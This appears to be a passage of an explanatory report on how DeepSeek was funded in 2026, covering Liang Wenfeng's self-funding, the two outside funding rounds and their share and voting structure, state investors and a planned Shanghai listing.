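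Self-funding also left DeepSeek with far less computing power than its American rivals, about a twentieth as much, Liang told investors. He thought the largest American models used some 800 billion parameters (learned numbers) for each token, while Chinese models used tens of billions. He said that training a model that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that even the whole first funding round would not pay for it. He blamed both the shortage of chips in China and having less capital, although in 2024 he had said that money had never been the problem. He added that researchers learn more slowly when they can run fewer experiments.

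Self-funding also made it hard for employees to tell what an option on the company's shares was worth, because without outside investors there was no recent share price. Gordon reports that rivals used options and high valuations to recruit DeepSeek's researchers.

### Did small investors pay for DeepSeek?

Many Chinese investors resent quantitative funds, and some see DeepSeek as a product of money taken from small investors. *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026) describes investors' mixture of pride and resentment. It says that quantitative funds could win with basic models and little effort in the industry's early years, when small investors made up much of the market and prices swung widely. After the July 2026 crash, many investors blamed the funds for selling together and driving prices down further. The essay argues that the funds made the fall worse but did not start it.

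Liang defended quantitative investing in a 2021 speech quoted by Xinmin Weekly, saying its future lay in using technology to make markets more efficient. A fund that buys underpriced shares does help to correct their price. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because before costs, High-Flyer can beat the index only if other investors do worse than the index. With so many small traders in the market, some of High-Flyer's excess returns surely came from them.

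But much of High-Flyer's gain in 2025 did not come from small investors' losses. Chinese quantitative funds that hold shares returned 35% on average that year and, according to the essay, the industry beat its benchmarks by an average of 16.75%. The two averages may cover different funds, but they suggest that about half of the gain came from a rising market, which benefited shareholders generally. It is therefore fair to say that small investors' losses helped pay for DeepSeek, but not that they paid for all of it.

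### No one to press for caution

Before 2026 no outside shareholder could demand revenue or caution from DeepSeek. ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour May 2026 meeting. Its introduction to Yu's interview two years earlier had noted that the company's mission statement did not mention safety. This matters because Liang told the investors that he hopes DeepSeek's models will eventually develop their own successors, which many AI researchers regard as especially dangerous.

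Earlier outside investment probably would not have made DeepSeek more careful. The investors at the meeting could ask about anything, and nothing in their questions about chips, data, products and the stock market suggests that they wanted more caution. Shareholders with votes might have pushed DeepSeek to earn more.

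## Why did DeepSeek take outside money in 2026, and who controls it now?

Liang took outside money to keep his researchers and buy more chips, judging by what he told investors in May 2026. The terms left him with almost all the votes.

### Employees and chips

In Gelonghui's copy of the leaked transcript, Liang says keeping the team together is the only interest DeepSeek cannot give up. If nobody leaves, he says, DeepSeek will certainly reach AGI, and other problems could only delay it by a year or so. He calls departures the company's biggest risk, but says the financing has largely eased it because employees now hold a fair number of options, worth a good deal of money.

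The round gave those options a price. Liang could have put in more money himself, but his employees would have learned little about their value from a price he both set and paid. This explains why he wanted outside investors, but not why he wanted so much from them, since a much smaller sale would also have set a price.

Chip purchases better explain the size of the round. Liang said he would buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price, would pay some premium, and would be delighted to spend the whole round within six months. Money in the bank earned about 2% a year, while a server paid for itself in ten months. But he doubted he could buy that many, and said spending 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be an excellent result for his purchasing department.

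In the same talk he said that money was certainly not the problem, even though he was raising 51 billion yuan and partly blamed a lack of capital for the American lead. He seems to have meant that money affects how soon DeepSeek reaches AGI but not whether it gets there. Sounding as if he could do without the investors also helped him in the negotiations.

Some people left despite the options. In September, 金融界 reported that ByteDance and Xiaomi had hired away some of DeepSeek's researchers, and that DeepSeek wanted to use part of its second funding round to recruit and keep staff.

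### The first round

Talks began in April 2026, and the round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan. According to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026), Liang put in about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund 5 billion. Most of the rest came from internet companies and investment firms.

The investors did not buy DeepSeek shares directly. The arrangement works like this:

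1. Investors put their money into a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli.
2. Hangzhou Chengli buys new shares in DeepSeek and becomes the registered shareholder.
3. Its general partner, a company called Hangzhou Chengce, votes those shares. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce.
4. The investors are entitled to their part of any gains, but they have no vote in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years.

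The lock-up and the lack of votes were terms of the deal, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report by The Information. The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that invested about 1 billion yuan. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* reports that the fund bought its shares directly, kept its vote and is free to sell. But its stake is less than 0.3% of DeepSeek, far too small to block a decision.

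These terms dealt with the fear of interference that people close to Liang had described in 2025. He told the investors that he had carefully chosen those whose interests were closest to DeepSeek's and who were least hostile to it.

Reports disagree about DeepSeek's valuation. Jiang gives about 400 billion yuan, including the new investment, while EMSNow reports "above" 330 billion. The introduction to the transcript that the China newsletter Sinocism translated gives about 367.5 billion before the investment, which implies well over 400 billion afterwards.

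The best figure for DeepSeek's valuation comes from a stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker whose subsidiary had put money into one of the investing funds. Korrun reported that the fund had paid 2.90 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion*, calculated that this implies a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) also relies on this filing. As a listed company, Korrun is accountable for the disclosure, and the company register supports it.

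### Where did Liang's 20 billion yuan go?

The first round raised DeepSeek's registered capital from 15 million to 16.447 million yuan. The new shares were therefore 8.8% of the company, worth 30.9 billion yuan at Korrun's valuation. The outside investors on 金融界's list put in a total of about 31 billion yuan, which accounts for all the new shares and leaves none for Liang's 20 billion.

Liang cannot have bought any of the 8.8% alongside the other investors. If those shares had sold for 51 billion yuan, DeepSeek would have been worth about 580 billion yuan, and Korrun's fund would have received only 0.5% for its money. Liang's published stake also leaves no room for extra shares.

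Liang's 20 billion may have been part of the round without buying any new shares in June, judging by the price outsiders paid. Outsiders put in 30.9 billion for 8.8%, which valued DeepSeek at 320 billion before their investment. That matches an agreed value of 300 billion plus Liang's 20 billion. His money and theirs add up to 50.9 billion, which the press could have rounded to 51.

Liang may have spent the 20 billion yuan on the shares he took in April, when he subscribed for the whole capital increase. Liu reports only the registered amount, and Liang may have paid far more. If he paid 20 billion yuan for that third of DeepSeek, he valued the company at 60 billion yuan, or roughly $9 billion. That is close to the $10 billion valuation investors were first discussing that month, and less than a fifth of the valuation at which they invested in June. He could also have given DeepSeek the money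 without taking shares for it, or promised to pay it later. No published source confirms any of these explanations.

Jiang's source said the 20 billion came "out of his own pocket", but it is also unclear how Liang raised so much cash. The sum is about four times one estimate of High-Flyer's 2025 revenue. He may have had large savings or borrowed against his shares.

### The leak and the second round

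DeepSeek began talks on a second round in July, weeks after closing the first. It wanted to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Then the transcript of the May meeting spread online, including Liang's remarks about depending on Nvidia chips and lagging behind the United States. The host had asked the investors not to share sensitive details such as the number of chips.

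Some prospective investors expected to sign agreements within days, but DeepSeek told them it would not sign that soon. Fan and Li's sources attributed the pause partly to Liang's frustration over the online reports. DeepSeek soon restarted the round, seeking 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the investment, and planned to sign in late August. The round closed in October, raising about 105.5 billion yuan. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) attributes the larger total to strong demand from investors. The leak seems to have delayed the round by some weeks and had little effect on DeepSeek's valuation.

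It is harder to say why DeepSeek wanted a second round so soon, when Liang had doubted that he could spend even 20 billion yuan in 2026. DoNews says the money was for data centres and more AI chips, and mentions reports that DeepSeek was designing its own chip. The higher valuation must have helped too. Investors now valued the company at over 40% more than in June, so DeepSeek could raise the same sum for a smaller stake.

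The new investors entered through Hangzhou Chengyan, a second partnership with Hangzhou Chengce as its general partner. 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) gives the percentage held by each of the partnership's 31 outside partners. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for its 9.5653%, so we can calculate what the others paid from their percentages.

| Investor | First round, billion yuan | Second round, billion yuan (mostly calculated) |
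|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and affiliated funds | 5 | 10 |
| China Mobile | – | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | – | 8 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
| China Life-linked fund | – | 5 |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 |
| JD.com | 3 | – |

DeepSeek again set the terms. 科创板日报 reports that some investors asked for concessions through the fund managers and learned that there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek vetted the investors and gave them little information. Some industrial companies could invest only through an investment firm's fund, so the 31 partners represent many more backers. Monolith's fund alone includes money from 13 listed companies, among them a mining group and a tea shop chain.

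Before the investors joined, Hangzhou Chengce held 5,000 yuan, or 83.33%, of Hangzhou Chengyan's 6,000 yuan in registered contributions. Its portion has since fallen to 0.0001%, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), but it still votes all the shares the others bought for over 100 billion.

Press reports value DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan after the investment, slightly more than the register implies. The register shows that the new shares made up 17.43% of the enlarged company, so if they cost 105.5 billion, the whole company was worth about 605 billion. Adding 105.5 billion to the reported value of 500 billion before the investment gives about the same total. The extra 10 billion in the press figure could be a mistake or something that the register does not show.

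Hangzhou Chengyan holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, slightly less than the 17.43% issued. At the price the other investors paid, the remaining 0.165% would cost about 0.98 billion yuan, the same amount the national AI fund invested in June. 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) reported in September that the fund planned to invest again, so the fund very probably bought the remaining shares directly.

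### Liang's stake and his votes

Both rounds issued new shares, which reduced every existing owner's percentage. As registered capital rose from 15 million to 19.919 million yuan, Liang's effective stake fell from 89.5% to

89.5% × 15 / 19.919 = 67.4%.

That agrees with IT之家's estimate. Liang's partners from High-Flyer now have about 7.9%, and the outside investors have 24.7%. Tencent, the largest outside investor, put in 20 billion yuan over two investments and has only about 4%.

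Liang's votes are a separate matter, because he also controls how the partnerships vote.

| Registered shareholder | Share of DeepSeek (mostly calculated) | Who votes it |
|---|---|---|
| Liang | 25.6% | Liang |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.7% | Ningbo Chengpu, apparently about two thirds owned by Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 7.0% | Hangzhou Chengce, 99% owned by Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 17.3% | Hangzhou Chengce |
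| National AI fund | 0.4% | The fund |

Liang therefore controls about 99.6% of the votes with two thirds of the economic interest. His direct holding has fallen below the one third he needs for a veto in his own name, but the votes he controls through the investors' partnerships more than make up for this. Even if he lost control of Ningbo Cheng'en, he would still have 49.9% of the votes, enough to block any change to the charter.

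The partnership agreements are private, and may let the investors remove the general partner in some circumstances or give them a say over particular decisions. The employees' options could reduce Liang's stake, because the five shareholders in the table own the whole company and any shares for employees must come from one of them or from a new issue.

### State investors

State investors supplied 27% of the money raised in the second round, or about 28 billion yuan, according to Yicai's Chinese edition. That corresponds to a stake of less than 5% in DeepSeek. The figure is plausible, since China Mobile, CITIC Securities, China Telecom and the funds linked to China Life and the investment bank CICC put in about 26 billion yuan between them, before counting the national AI fund. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the participants as among China's most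 powerful state-backed institutions.

Liang reportedly worried in 2025 that links to Beijing would put off users abroad. He evidently decided that the money, or the support that came with it, was worth that risk, but he generally did not give state investors votes. 科创板日报 reports that one state investor did not invest because its rules barred it from investing through the partnership.

The state can influence DeepSeek without owning shares. DeepSeek operates under Chinese law, wants to list on a Chinese exchange and needs domestic chips that are in short supply, and officials can use any of these to put pressure on it. State shareholders may give officials better information and another way to make requests, but this adds little to the power they already had.

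### A listing in Shanghai

In late September DeepSeek appointed Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture capital firm Hillhouse, as its first chief financial officer. It has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, whose investment arm owns shares in DeepSeek, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Yicai's Chinese edition reported on 19 November that DeepSeek planned to file by the end of 2026 and list in 2027.

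This timetable looks tight. In September CITIC was still examining the company, and the two had not signed a formal agreement for "listing tutoring", the preparation that Chinese companies complete under a securities firm before they apply to list. DeepSeek does not have to make a profit first, because guidance that the Shanghai exchange published on 17 June opens the STAR Market to unprofitable developers of large AI models if they have strong technology and at least one model in wide use. DoNews calls the rules practically tailor-made for DeepSeek, though they would also suit other Chinese laboratories.

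A listing would eventually give outsiders votes. 腾讯科技, which belongs to DeepSeek's largest outside investor, reported that the lock-up for second-round investors might be cut to three years to meet listing rules. If that period runs from the closing, they could sell from about late 2029, well before the first-round investors could.

If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, and both investor partnerships later handed their shares to their members, Liang would still control about 68% of the votes through his own holding and Ningbo Cheng'en. That is just above the two thirds he needs to change the charter alone. Another large share issue would take him below two thirds but leave him well above half.

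Jiang's sources were therefore right that Liang would keep control, at least for the next few years. The investors may still influence how he uses it. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* says that attention has turned to whether DeepSeek can deliver matching commercial results. In May, an investor asked Liang how he would balance pure research against the demands of public shareholders. He said he thought he could do both, and that in the worst case, API sales might be enough to support a listed company.

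The strongest pressure on Liang could come from his employees. He used their options to address the one risk he considered serious, and after a listing the value of those options would change every trading day. Shareholders who disliked his spending on research could not outvote him, but they could sell. A long fall in the share price would make it easier for ByteDance to hire his researchers.
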